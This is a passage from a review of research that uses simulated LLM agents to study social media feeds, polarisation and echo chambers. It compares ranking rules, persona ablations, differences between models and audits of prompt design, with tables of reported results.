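Researchers can also keep the writers the same and change only the feed. They run the same simulated users under two or more ranking rules and compare the results. Most of these experiments record whom users respond to or how varied their feeds are, and only two of the simulations below record what users think.

### Contact across party lines

In an early example, *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023) ran 500 GPT-3.5 agents through one simulated day in July 2020. The agents' personas were based on American survey respondents who used Twitter. Agents picked real news stories and shared them with a comment. Other agents then liked or commented on those posts, and their reactions changed how posts were ranked for the agents that came next.

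The first feed showed each agent the most popular posts from the 30 accounts it followed, most of which shared its politics. The second showed the most popular posts from everyone. The third, the "bridging" feed, ranked everyone's posts by how many likes they had from the party opposed to the author's. The table gives the E-I index as percentages. Toxicity is a rudeness score from Perspective API, an automated text-rating tool.

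| Feed | Comments across party lines | Likes across party lines | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts | 5.5% | 1.5% | 0.09 |
| Everyone, by popularity | 15% | 11% | 0.13 |
| Everyone, by cross-party likes | 66.5% | 41% | 0.07 |

In the second feed, agents responded to upsetting posts from the other side, and those responses pushed the posts higher. The bridging feed seemed to avoid this problem. It had more contact between the parties and less rudeness than either of the other feeds.

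Some of that success follows from the ranking rule, since a feed that selects posts for their cross-party likes will probably collect more of those likes. The comments and the toxicity score are better evidence, because the rule doesn't select for them. But the bridging feed also favoured topics that cut across party lines, such as LGBTQ representation in country music, so agents may have been more polite because they were discussing different stories. Showing the same stories in all three feeds would test this.

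Törnberg and colleagues also report a single figure for each feed, with no range across repeated runs. They call the results preliminary and warn that language models tend to be more polite than real users.

### Who gets followed

Unlike the agents in that experiment, those on Larooij and Törnberg's platform can change whom they follow, so a feed can shape the network over time. Each agent sees five posts from accounts it follows and five widely reposted ones from strangers. Larooij and Törnberg tested four other ways of choosing the strangers' posts and two changes that hid information about users. They made each change more extreme than a real platform would, to find the largest effect it could have.

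Attention on the original platform was very unequal. The top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but partisanship explained only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers (a correlation of 0.11).

Showing strangers' posts in chronological order reduced inequality in follower counts the most. The most-followed user had 56 followers on average, down from 203. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 if everyone has the same number and approaches 1 if one person has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. However, party segregation did not fall, and partisan users gained a larger advantage. Larooij and Törnberg cite earlier research suggesting that people use chronological feeds less.

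The bridging feed picked posts whose wording scored highly for empathy and reasoning. It raised the share of follower ties that crossed party lines from 8% to 13%. The gain was small, and one of the five runs of the original platform reached 13% without it. The bridging feed also weakened the link between partisanship and attention, but it concentrated attention on a narrow set of high-scoring posts. Boosting posts from the other party changed very little.

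Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. But the original platform has a simple one, which fills half of every feed with the most reposted content from strangers. The chronological version is a fairer test of their claim. Party blocs remained in that version, which supports their conclusion about segregation, although the blocs could still come from the personas. Inequality fell a lot, so the ranking does seem to affect who gets noticed.

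### Getting agents to engage with news

Li and colleagues compare the volume, position and source of news posts on one platform. Every feed has 40 posts, so added news replaces other content. They count likes, comments, reposts and follows as actions.

| Change to the feed | Actions on news per step | News as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added in random places | 0.227 | 7.6% |
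| Four news posts added in random places | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two added, with celebrities shown as the source | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Two added, in first and third place | 1.618 | 40.8% |

Putting a celebrity's name on a news post raised total engagement about as much as doubling the number of posts, mostly through reposts and follows. Position had a far larger effect than either, but that effect may have little to do with news. In the unmodified feed, the first three posts received 70% of all engagement, and a post in first place received as much engagement whether or not it was news. If the top three places shared that 70% equally, any two of them would get about 47%. The news posts got 40.8%, so their position alone could explain the result.

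People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas an agent receives all 40 posts in one prompt. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of the effect and suggest separating a post's rank from its position in the prompt.

They also compare the added-news conditions with a field experiment on YouTube. For each percentage point of news added to the feed, news gained 1.33 points as a share of the agents' actions when two posts were added, and 1.11 when four were added. The figure for people was 1.36 points of viewing. An agent that picked posts at random would show a gain of about 1 point. The agents' extra interest in news was therefore 0.33 points with two added posts, which is close to the 0.36 for people, but only 0.11 with four.

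The platform's rules can also hide an effect of the feed. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) compared a chronological feed with two recommenders that matched posts to each agent's profile, one using a general-purpose language model and the other a model trained on Twitter data. Agents saw ten posts per round in every condition, and the table gives the average number of actions they took.

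| Rules for the agents | Chronological | General recommender | Twitter-trained recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 12 actions | 11.2 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| At most 20 actions | 15.6 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Prompt to act realistically and reason first | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

With a limit of 12 actions, nearly every agent came close to the limit, so the feeds looked equivalent. When the limit was raised, agents were slightly more active on the Twitter-trained recommender's feed, but they took an implausible 17 actions on ten posts. The realistic prompt made the number of actions plausible but removed the difference between feeds. With a larger version of the same model and a slightly weaker prompt, there was still a clear difference, with 13.0 actions on the chronological feed and 16.2 on the Twitter-trained one. Whether a personalised feed increased engagement therefore varied with the limit, the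 prompt and the size of the model.

### Feeds that narrow over time

Two closed-loop simulations measure what the recommender shows people after it has learned from their reactions. *SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a short-video app with 20 agents. In each round, an agent reads text descriptions of five videos and chooses whether to watch, like, comment on, save, skip or dislike each one. The recommender then retrains on those choices. The catalogue has more than 4,000 real videos in 21 broad categories with subcategories.

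They measure variety with entropy:

entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of an agent's videos in category c. Five videos from one category give an entropy of 0, a three-two split between two categories gives 0.67, and five different categories give 1.61, the maximum for a list of five.

Entropy fell sharply in the first few rounds. It partly recovered when the personas included a reason for using the app, such as entertainment or escapism, but stayed low when the personas had personality scores instead. Agents also reacted less favourably as variety fell, which Sukiennik and colleagues attribute to boredom. Trilling's thermostat comparison involves this kind of corrective reaction, but here it did not reliably restore variety. The agents with personality scores also became less satisfied, and their feeds stayed narrow.

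Some of the narrowing came from the agents' own tastes. One agent that started out interested in history watched a video about Soviet leaders, then skipped the next history video because it was about a different part of history.

The paper also counts how many users are in a filter bubble, which it defines as seeing fewer categories than the median user. This count is hard to interpret because it can never exceed half of the users and would stay the same if everyone's feed lost half of its categories.

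Their proposed remedies are not well established either. They varied how many of the first round's videos matched each agent's stated interests. Final variety was highest when all of the videos matched, but it was also high when none or a quarter did, and it was lower at the default of half. They conclude that less matching leads to more variety, but the result for full matching doesn't fit this, and with only 20 agents the pattern could be chance. Giving comments and saves more weight than likes, and counting skips against a video, raised both variety and satisfaction compared with the default.

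Yang and colleagues use thousands of agents to compare types of recommender. Traditional recommenders treat each product as a separate item and score it against the shopper's history. Generative ones identify a product by producing a short series of codes that runs from broad to specific. The overlap figures below are the average Jaccard similarity between two shoppers' lists after 15 cycles. Jaccard similarity is the number of products on both lists divided by the number on at least one. With lists of five, one shared product gives 0.11 and two give 0.25.

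| Recommender | Type | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Gini coefficient, toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing than traditional ones. The office results support this, and the variety of categories in each shopper's list tended to fall more slowly with generative recommenders. The toy results are mixed. OneRec ended with the most overlap between shoppers, and the two generative recommenders concentrated their recommendations on fewer products than the traditional ones.

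Recommendations could also narrow in a way that product categories don't show. For office products, TIGER's ten most common opening codes made up 27% of its recommendations in the first cycle and 87% in the last. It still recommended different products, but from far fewer parts of the catalogue.

The agents had to choose one product from every list, so even a shopper who disliked all five gave the recommender a reason to offer more products like them. A version in which agents choose at random would show how much of the narrowing comes from repeated retraining and how much from the agents' preferences. Each configuration also ran only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

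### Recommending contacts or posts

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues measure attitudes directly. Their network has 100 agents, each with about five contacts. In each of 200 steps, one agent writes a post about remote work, and everyone who receives it states an updated opinion. The agents remember nothing else between steps.

A platform can recommend contacts or posts. To simulate recommended contacts, the researchers add 200 permanent ties before the run begins. To simulate recommended posts, they show each post to four additional people and leave the network unchanged. In both cases, the program selects people by shared contacts alone or by a score that combines closeness in the network with similarity of opinion. By comparison, they describe PolicySim, another 2026 simulation, as combining a recommender and policies that control exposure with connections that change during the run.

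Each condition ran ten times, using the same ten networks and sets of starting opinions as the others, which makes small differences easier to detect. Without recommendations, variance ended at 0.64. All four kinds of recommendation raised it, by between 0.05 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.10) and 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21). Extremity rose by between 0.10 and 0.12, from 0.80. Recommending contacts and recommending posts had broadly similar effects.

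### Why the number of exposures matters

Those recommendations changed who read each post and also increased the number of readers. Without recommendations, a post reaches about five people, so 200 posts produce about 1,000 exposures. Showing each post to four more people raises the total to about 1,800. Adding 200 ties has the same effect, because each tie gives two people one more contact, for an average of four more contacts per person.

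Reading more posts could polarise these agents even if the program picked the extra readers at random, because almost any extra post gives them another chance to become more extreme. In separate tests with three language models, agents became more extreme in their existing view in 18–23% of cases after reading a more moderate post from their own side, and in 27–40% of cases after reading a post from the opposite side. Neither shift would ever happen under an averaging rule.

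To match the number of exposures, the researchers stopped each run with recommendations once it reached the total from the run without them. These runs lasted 113 steps on average, close to the expected 111 (1,000 exposures divided by nine readers per post).

| Condition, at equal exposure | Variance | Extremity |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Contacts, by shared contacts | 0.68 | 0.85 |
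| Contacts, by closeness and opinion | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Posts, by shared contacts | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Posts, by closeness and opinion | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The smallest increase in variance shrank from 0.05 to 0.04 and the largest from 0.12 to 0.08. So volume explains part of the effect, and the choice of readers may explain the rest. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues report no significance test for the matched differences.

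If the problem comes from which readers are shown each post, a platform could fix it with a better recommender. If it comes from how many posts people see, a better recommender won't help much, and the platform would have to show them fewer.

Stopping a run early is an imperfect solution because agents then read about 113 different posts, while the comparison group reads 200. A cleaner control would run for all 200 steps and show each post to four extra agents picked at random. The number of posts read would then match throughout, and only the choice of readers would differ. Feeds of fixed length, such as Larooij and Törnberg's ten posts or Li and colleagues' 40, mostly avoid the problem because each recommended post replaces another.

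More recommendations generally made variance rise faster, but they did not always increase polarisation. In some cases, very large numbers of recommendations left variance lower than moderate numbers did. One possible reason is that posts with enough extra readers start to reach people who disagree.

### What the prompt already suggests

The agents' tendency to become more extreme may come partly from their instructions, which present this as one way people can react. The prompt for updating an opinion describes three possible reactions: a post that agrees with the agent can strengthen its view, a convincing one can win it over, and a strongly opposed or dismissive one can make it hold its view more firmly. The prompt doesn't require any of these reactions, and it states that one post usually changes little.

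This also affects the tone test, in which a rude post about remote work persuaded agents less than a polite one. The prompt lists dismissive posts as a possible cause of resistance, so the model may have been following that hint. Repeating the test without the hint would show how much of the effect remains.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also compared their agents with numerical models. They set up two groups of 20 agents, one with opinions at −1 and the other at +1, with few ties between the groups, and varied the number of ties within each group. The variance of the LLM agents' opinions changed differently over time in each network. The researchers point out that the DeGroot model always ends in consensus, and that in the Friedkin-Johnsen model the expected polarisation doesn't depend on ties within groups.

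The second claim depends on how the model assigns weights. Suppose people give equal weight to their first opinion and to each contact. Contacts on their own side then cancel out of the equation, and someone who starts at +1 ends at:

final opinion = 1 / (1 + 2k)

where k is the number of contacts on the other side. If susceptibility is fixed at 0.8 instead, a person's contacts share 80% of the weight however many there are, so friendly contacts dilute the opposing ones. With the average number of contacts in these networks, the same person would end at about 0.30 in the sparsest network and 0.76 in the densest. Numerical models can therefore respond to ties within groups. The tone test is a better argument for language models, since the numerical ones ignore tone.

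### Repeating an echo chamber experiment

*Decoding Echo Chambers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a smaller simulation in which 50 agents hold beliefs from −2 to +2 and exchange opinions for 30 days. It compares three types of network: small-world (tight clusters with short paths between them), scale-free (a few users with many contacts) and random. The recommender shows agents only contacts whose beliefs are within 2 points of their own. This filter is quite weak, since an agent at +1 can still read one at −1. If beliefs are spread evenly over the five whole numbers, about 76% of pairs can read each other.

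Sarangi and colleagues rebuilt this simulation in their own software and averaged five runs. The table shows changes from start to finish, with the original result first and the repeat second. Neighbour correlation measures how closely agents' beliefs match those of their contacts, and disagreement measures the gaps between contacts' beliefs.

| Network | Variance | Neighbour correlation | Disagreement |
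|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | +0.58, +0.52 | +0.40, +0.30 | −0.19, +0.02 |
| Scale-free | +0.58, +0.59 | +0.67, +0.58 | −0.47, −0.36 |
| Random | +0.94, +0.46 | +0.49, +0.35 | +0.16, +0.05 |

The repeat reproduced the scale-free result well. In the small-world network, disagreement between contacts fell in the original but not in the repeat, so part of the original evidence for an echo chamber there was not reproduced. The random network had the largest rise in variance in the original and the smallest in the repeat. Running the original code also gave different figures from the published ones, so the new software is not the only possible cause of the differences.

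Wang and colleagues concluded that random networks don't produce severe echo chambers, even though the variance of opinions rose most in those networks. The findings are compatible because people can become more divided overall while still having contacts they disagree with.

Sarangi and colleagues then changed the feed on the scale-free network. Variance started at about 2.13. It ended at 2.72 when agents read people with similar beliefs, 2.43 when the feed ignored beliefs, and 1.80 when it favoured people with distant beliefs. About half of the rise seen with similar beliefs therefore happened without any filter by belief. Wang and colleagues similarly found that echo chambers still formed when they removed the recommender. Sarangi and colleagues' filters may also change how many people each agent reads, which could explain some of the difference here too.

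Reading distant views did not break up the local clusters. Neighbour correlation ended at 0.41 with distant views and 0.45 with the unfiltered feed, both slightly higher than the 0.38 with similar views. A platform could therefore make its users less divided overall without making their contacts more varied.

Changing the agents had effects of a similar size. In a version with a Twitter-like platform, variance reached 2.99. It reached only 2.70 when agents no longer saw their own past beliefs, and 2.39 when their memory was also simplified. The total drop of 0.60 is about twice the difference between the similar-views feed and the unfiltered one. With a small Qwen model in place of GPT-4o-mini, variance still increased, but neighbour correlation turned slightly negative, so the echo chamber pattern was gone.

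Wang and colleagues also propose two remedies for agents with extreme views and report that both help. One shows the agents an opposing opinion, and the other shows them general messages about keeping an open mind, such as that issues are rarely black and white. The result for the second remedy may not carry over to people, because a language model may treat such a message as an instruction.

### Why the results differ

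| Study | Change to the feed | Outcome measured | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Törnberg and colleagues (2023) | Popular posts from everyone, not only followed accounts | Cross-party comments; toxicity | Both up |
| Törnberg and colleagues (2023) | Ranking by cross-party likes | Cross-party comments; toxicity | Comments up sharply; toxicity down |
| Larooij and Törnberg | Chronological order | Inequality of attention; party segregation | Inequality down; segregation not reduced |
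| Larooij and Törnberg | Ranking by empathy and reasoning | Cross-party ties | Slightly up |
| Larooij and Törnberg | More posts from the other party | Cross-party ties | Little change |
| Li and colleagues | News added, moved up or given a celebrity source | Engagement with news | Up, most of all when moved up |
| Sarangi and colleagues | Personalised, not chronological | Number of actions | Up or unchanged, depending on settings |
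| Sukiennik and colleagues | Repeated retraining on feedback | Variety of videos | Down, with partial recovery in one version |
| Yang and colleagues | Generative, not traditional, recommender | Overlap between users' lists | Lower for office products; mixed for toys |
| Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues | Extra contacts or extra readers | Variance of opinions | Up, less so at equal exposure |
| Wang and colleagues | Only contacts with similar beliefs | Variance of opinions | Up, but echo chambers also form without the filter |
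| Sarangi and colleagues, repeating Wang and colleagues | Distant beliefs, not similar ones | Variance of opinions | Down |

The results conflict most clearly on the effect of showing people posts from the other side. It did almost nothing on Larooij and Törnberg's platform, increased both contact and rudeness in the 2023 experiment, and made opinions less divided in Sarangi and colleagues' repeat. Much of the difference depends on whether agents can ignore what they see. An agent choosing whom to follow can see a post from the other party and ignore its author, but an agent in the belief simulations has to read what it is shown and then restate its belief, so the feed can affect its attitude directly. People on a real platform can scroll past posts, so the belief simulations probably overstate a feed's effect, whether it makes opinions more or less divided.

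The two bridging feeds produced different results because they were designed and measured differently. The 2023 version ranked the whole feed and measured comments on the posts in it, so changing the ranking immediately changed what agents could comment on. The later version controlled only half of the feed and measured follower ties, which also depend on the other half and on each agent's preference for its own party. It also promoted posts written in a thoughtful style, but a thoughtful post can still appeal to only one party.

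Prompts probably matter as well. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tell their agents that an opposing post can make people hold their views more firmly, and the agents often respond that way. To test whether the prompt explains the conflicting results, researchers could run the same agents with the same prompt on both platforms and show everyone the same number of posts. If opposing posts still reduced variance on only one platform, the network or the feed would have to be the cause.

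## Tests of whether polarisation comes from the agents' design

Researchers can test whether personas cause polarisation by deleting sentences from them and rerunning the simulation. Michailidis and colleagues did this on Larooij and Törnberg's platform, where the agents had sorted themselves into party blocs. They kept the feed rules, the news archive and the agents' possible actions the same, and ran each version ten times with 500 agents and 5,000 steps.

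### Deleting the political sentences

The researchers removed partisan statements from the personas in three stages:

1. The agent's loves and hates, such as "You hate Donald Trump". The full personas include these if the survey respondent gave a rating of at least 90 or at most 10 out of 100.
2. Its party, such as "You are a strong Democrat".
3. Its vote in 2020.

Even the shortest persona kept the respondent's ideology, demographics, interests and view of the country's most important problems, so an agent could still be, for example, slightly liberal and worried about health care.

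With full personas, almost no follower ties crossed party lines, and removing the loves and hates did not change this. Removing the party label as well produced the largest increase in cross-party ties. Removing the vote too brought them close to 21.5% for both parties, the rate among US legislators on Twitter. A network with 21.5% cross-party ties is still heavily segregated, although Michailidis and colleagues describe the change as a move toward almost full integration.

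Each agent also has a public biography of up to 140 characters, which other agents read when deciding whether to follow it. Removing the same statements from only the biographies had little effect. The segregation therefore came mainly from the agents' own instructions and much less from the statements in other agents' biographies, although agents could presumably still guess an author's politics from the posts.

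The agents were polarised before they interacted. In a questionnaire each answered alone, every Democratic agent with a full persona described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent described Democrats the same way. The agents also favoured their own party by 15 points more, on a 100-point scale, than the survey respondents on whom the personas were based. Removing the loves and hates from the personas eliminated this difference, but removing anything further made the agents less partisan than the respondents.

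No version of the personas matched every benchmark. The agents with realistic feelings about the parties had almost no cross-party ties, while those with realistic ties had feelings about the parties that were too mild. A researcher could have judged either version valid by checking only the benchmark it matched. The benchmarks are also imperfect, since legislators are not ordinary users.

### Why a few sentences matter so much

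Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the explanation is salience. A survey records a respondent's position on every question, but not necessarily how much they care about it. Researchers turn each answer into a sentence, and the language model receives all of these sentences as instructions every time it acts. A respondent who voted for Joe Biden but thinks mostly about wine therefore becomes an agent that acts as a Biden voter in every decision.

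To test whether political statements dominate because the personas contain little else, the researchers added "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half. The extra non-political content might have diluted the political statements, but party segregation stayed the same. However, the agents also sorted themselves by soccer, and they generally did so more as the researchers removed political statements. This fits the salience explanation, since the remaining sentences seemed to have more influence.

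Soccer never divided the agents as much as politics did, so the model does not weight all the sentences in a persona equally. It may have learned from its training data that party matters more than sport. The agents also share and discuss news headlines, which probably mention parties more often than soccer. The personas had only one sentence about sport but several about politics, so the test does not rule out that a much richer persona would weaken the effect of politics.

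### The pull toward agreement

Partisan personas make agents' views diverge, but the underlying language models often make them converge. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Chuang and colleagues in which networks of LLM agents tended to converge on the scientifically accurate answer unless the researchers gave them a tendency such as confirmation bias. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites a related finding that agents instructed to argue for one perspective drift toward the model's own biases.

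In a pilot, Nasim and Fay let agents choose their own opening opinions. Every agent hedged, and all the opinions scored exactly 0 on a scale from −1 to +1, so the researchers had to assign starting attitudes to get any disagreement.

In the main experiments, a network of agents discusses eight claims, some false, some contested and some well supported. Two LLM campaigners send the agents messages for and against each claim. A separate model scores the agents' opinions after the run, so the measurement cannot affect the discussion.

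The average opinion drifted even without a campaign, by an amount that depended on the claim. For some claims, this drift accounted for a sizeable part of the apparent campaign effect. Opinions also consistently became more alike. After the researchers allowed for drift, the direction of change depended more on how well the evidence supported the claim than on which campaigner was arguing. The campaigners did not always argue for their assigned side, particularly when the evidence was against it.

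This may also explain why only the outlet on the girl's side had much effect on the marriage question in Zhang and colleagues' Zimbabwe simulation. The language model itself may have favoured that side. The parallel is loose because marriage customs are not a factual question, but running the same outlets with a different model would test this explanation.

### How much depends on the model

Agents' opinions converge more strongly with some language models than with others. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) runs the same discussion about subsidies for electric cars with six models. Ten agents talk for 20 rounds and fill in a six-item questionnaire after each round. Their answers give an opinion score between −1 and +1. In the mixed version, the personas range evenly from sceptics to enthusiasts. In the committed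 version, five agents are strongly in favour and five strongly against.

As a control, the researchers had agents answer the questionnaire every round without any discussion. The table shows the final standard deviation of opinions. The mixed populations started with a standard deviation of 0.47.

| Model | Mixed, no discussion | Mixed, discussion | Committed, no discussion | Committed, discussion |
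|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | Not tested | Not tested |

Without the control, in which the agents did not talk, a researcher could easily misread these results. The spread of opinions in the mixed Claude Opus 5 population fell from 0.47 to 0.16 during the discussion. The agents ended up just as close in the control, so the fall is not evidence that debate produced consensus. With GPT-4.1, the spread fell by 0.13 during the discussion, but the discussion's effect was twice that because opinions moved apart in the control.

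Committed agents never changed sides without a discussion. When they had one, 40% of the Claude Opus 5 agents left their assigned side, but none of the GPT-4.1 agents did. Researchers using only Claude Opus 5 might therefore conclude that debate resolves disputes, while those using only GPT-4.1 might conclude that it leaves people entrenched.

The model also affected whom agents listened to when they had a choice. Agents running on GPT-4.1 picked peers with similar views and kept two camps apart, but those running on GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such preference. Populations that started neutral always converged rather than polarising.

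The models ranked similarly on a second topic, a four-day working week (correlation 0.95). But the populations were small, and each condition had only three to five runs. The control also removes the step in which agents write a statement, so it does not isolate the effect of hearing others.

Models also respond differently to repetition, which matters because a news agent in MAWM argues for the same answer in every round. People tend to rate a claim as more true if they have seen it before. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) showed four models five short feeds in which one tweet kept reappearing, then had them rate that tweet and three new ones.

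Bouleimen and colleagues found that repeating tweets raised Gemma-3-4B's truth ratings but not its other ratings. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated tweets higher for truth, interest, importance and sentiment, which suggests a general effect of familiarity. Repetition had no effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings. Llama-3.1-8B's truth ratings rose slightly, while its other ratings tended to fall. The same simulated news campaign might therefore benefit from repetition with one model but not with another.

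### Separating the model from the persona

Most simulations run every agent on the same model, so they cannot compare the model's influence with the persona's. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) mixed up to four models on one platform and rotated which model played which persona. The personas came from AI agents' accounts on Moltbook, and no prompt identified the model behind an agent.

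With two language models on the platform, the model an agent ran on explained 10.2% of the variation in how many comments its posts received, and the agent's persona explained 8.6%. With four models, the model explained 31.7% and the persona 5.6%. Agents running on gpt-oss-20b received 1.42 times their proportional share of comments. The same persona got 23% fewer comments per post when it ran on Magistral-Small instead.

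This evidence concerns attention rather than attitudes, and personas drawn from AI accounts may differ less than personas drawn from people. But comments also push posts up the feed on this platform. If a researcher ran each news outlet on a different model, an outlet could reach more readers because of its model's writing style, and the researcher might attribute this to the outlet's editorial stance.

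### Personality mixes

Personas can also affect polarisation even when they don't mention politics. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) varies the personalities of 100 agents who discuss gun control, immigration and other topics for 30 rounds. Each persona describes five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The agents give their opinions privately on a scale from −3 to +3.

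On gun control, the variance of opinions averaged 1.34 in the baseline population, 0.30 when agents were highly agreeable and 2.71 when they were highly neurotic. In one typical run, the agreeable population ended with 98 agents on one side and 2 on the other, while the neurotic population split 51 to 49. Despite this low variance, the agreeable agents were more extreme on average than the baseline agents across topics, and only 25 of their 598 replies went to someone on the other side, compared with 72 of 435 at baseline.

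Openness and agreeableness also interacted. Raising openness increased variance from 0.53 to 1.38 among disagreeable agents but reduced it from 0.97 to 0.44 among agreeable ones. This pattern appeared in three of the four models that passed Bin Tareaf's check that their agents took on the assigned personalities. In the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, raising openness increased variance regardless of agreeableness.

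The feed did not cause most of these differences. When Bin Tareaf removed the recommender's usual preference for posts by authors with similar opinions, 33 of 36 effects kept the same direction.

This result is hard to apply to people. Describing an agent as extremely agreeable in its prompt comes close to telling it to agree, so the convergence may be another case of a model following its instructions. The agents' personalities, as measured by a questionnaire, closely matched the assigned ones, but this doesn't show that agreeable people would behave the same way in a group.

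### Prompts that suggest the result

Some prompts instruct agents to show the behaviour that the study is meant to discover. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reviews 576 simulation studies from 350 papers against six requirements. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another, keep a memory, receive no instructions that steer the outcome, and not know what the experiment is about. The sixth requirement is that researchers who claim a simulation resembles human society should compare it with human data.

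Of the 576 studies, 91.1% failed at least one requirement. Of the studies on polarisation and echo chambers that gave enough detail to judge, only 46.4% avoided steering the agents. The reviewers also tested whether models could tell what a study was about. They gave six recent models the instructions from each study and asked, and the models answered correctly 65.2% of the time.

These counts are rough. The reviewers also used language models to judge whether prompts steered the agents, but GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28% of the studies and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73%. The models also tended to classify ordinary personality descriptions as steering when human experts did not. In addition, a model that can identify an experiment when asked won't necessarily behave differently while taking part in one.

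The reproductions are stronger evidence. The reviewers reran five published experiments with changes to the design.

| Experiment | Original design | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Prompt tells agents to show confirmation bias | Instruction removed | Believers fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies | Prompt states who likes whom | Agents work it out from conversation | Groups of three that fit "balance theory" fell from 61% to 34% |
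| Telephone game | Prompt asks agents to pass on a message accurately | Instruction removed | The message lost its meaning faster |
| Following the herd | Prompt gives the number of agents who chose each answer | Agents hear the others' views in a discussion | Agents followed the herd less often |
| Network growth | Prompt shows how many friends each agent has | Agents get to know one another by talking | Some agents still gained far more friends than others |

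In the fake news experiment, the original prompt told agents to be more inclined to believe whatever fit their existing beliefs. The agents repeated this instruction in their reasoning and endorsed the false story. Without the instruction, agents often called for independent verification, and in most runs with false scientific claims, nearly all of them rejected the story within five rounds.

*The PIMMUR Principles* treats the original finding of confirmation bias as an artefact. That seems right for the bias itself, but a third of the agents still believed the fake news on average, so not all of the belief came from the instruction. The result also fits the pattern that Chuang and colleagues reported, in which agents move toward accurate answers by default and researchers have to add something to the prompt to get lasting disagreement. Neither version shows how much confirmation bias would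 be realistic.

The other reproductions don't all isolate the prompt's effect. The new version of the herd experiment replaces the number of agents behind each answer with a conversation, so agents may follow the majority less because it is harder to identify. The friends-and-enemies experiment isolates the prompt's effect better. Adding conversation alone hardly changed the result, while hiding the experiment's purpose reduced the share of balanced groups by 26 percentage points.

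The reviewers chose five papers with complete code and known problems, so the reproductions do not show how often simulations fail in general. The network result held after a substantial redesign, which is some evidence that an effect can persist without its original prompt.

### Audits of small design choices

A prompt can affect a simulation's outcome even when it doesn't suggest what the outcome should be. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues tested this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. They continued the work in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026).

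In the later paper, two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when their personas were written in plain prose and 23.0% when the same content was a descriptive bullet list. Against opponents that followed fixed strategies, the same change in format made an average difference of 27 percentage points. The effect was larger between two agents probably because each was responding to another whose behaviour had also changed. With DeepSeek, however, the effect was smaller between two agents than against fixed opponents.

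The game does not involve news or opinions, but Ye and colleagues also audited an echo chamber simulation in which 100 agents with different views on AI regulation post, repost and reply for 15 rounds. The network and the agents' stances stay fixed, so the audit measures whom agents interact with and cannot show whether their attitudes would change.

The table shows how much each design choice changed the share of interactions between agents on the same side. A change of 0.05 is five percentage points.

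| Design choice varied | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona in prose or bullet points | 0.051 | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.072 |
| How often agents are active | 0.032 | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.070 |
| Length of memory | 0.011 | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.058 |
| Number of posts in the feed | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

The effect of memory on GPT-5.2 and the two feed effects of 0.006 could be due to chance. When the persona format changed, GPT-5.2's agents took the same kind of action 99.7% of the time, but they chose the same person to repost or reply to only 55.1% of the time. An evaluation that counted only posts and replies would have missed the difference in whom they chose.

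Some of these effects are as large as the effects of changes researchers might want to study. In the earlier paper, starting with somewhat more network ties between like-minded agents raised the same-side share from 0.46 to 0.54. With GPT-5.2, reformatting the persona changed the share by about two-thirds as much.

The two papers report different effects for some settings. In the first, doubling the feed from five to ten posts made GPT-5.2 agents interact more with their own side, while memory and activity had no significant effect. In the second, feed size had almost no effect with the same model, but activity did have an effect. The first paper's feed result may have been chance or depended on another detail of the simulation. One audit is not enough to establish which settings are safe to ignore.

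### How strong a claim can be

Ye and colleagues argue that a scientific claim should be no stronger than the audit behind it. They set different standards for three kinds of claim:

- **Exploration.** A simulation that suggests a hypothesis needs only modest checks, enough to show that the result does not come from a single prompt, run or model.
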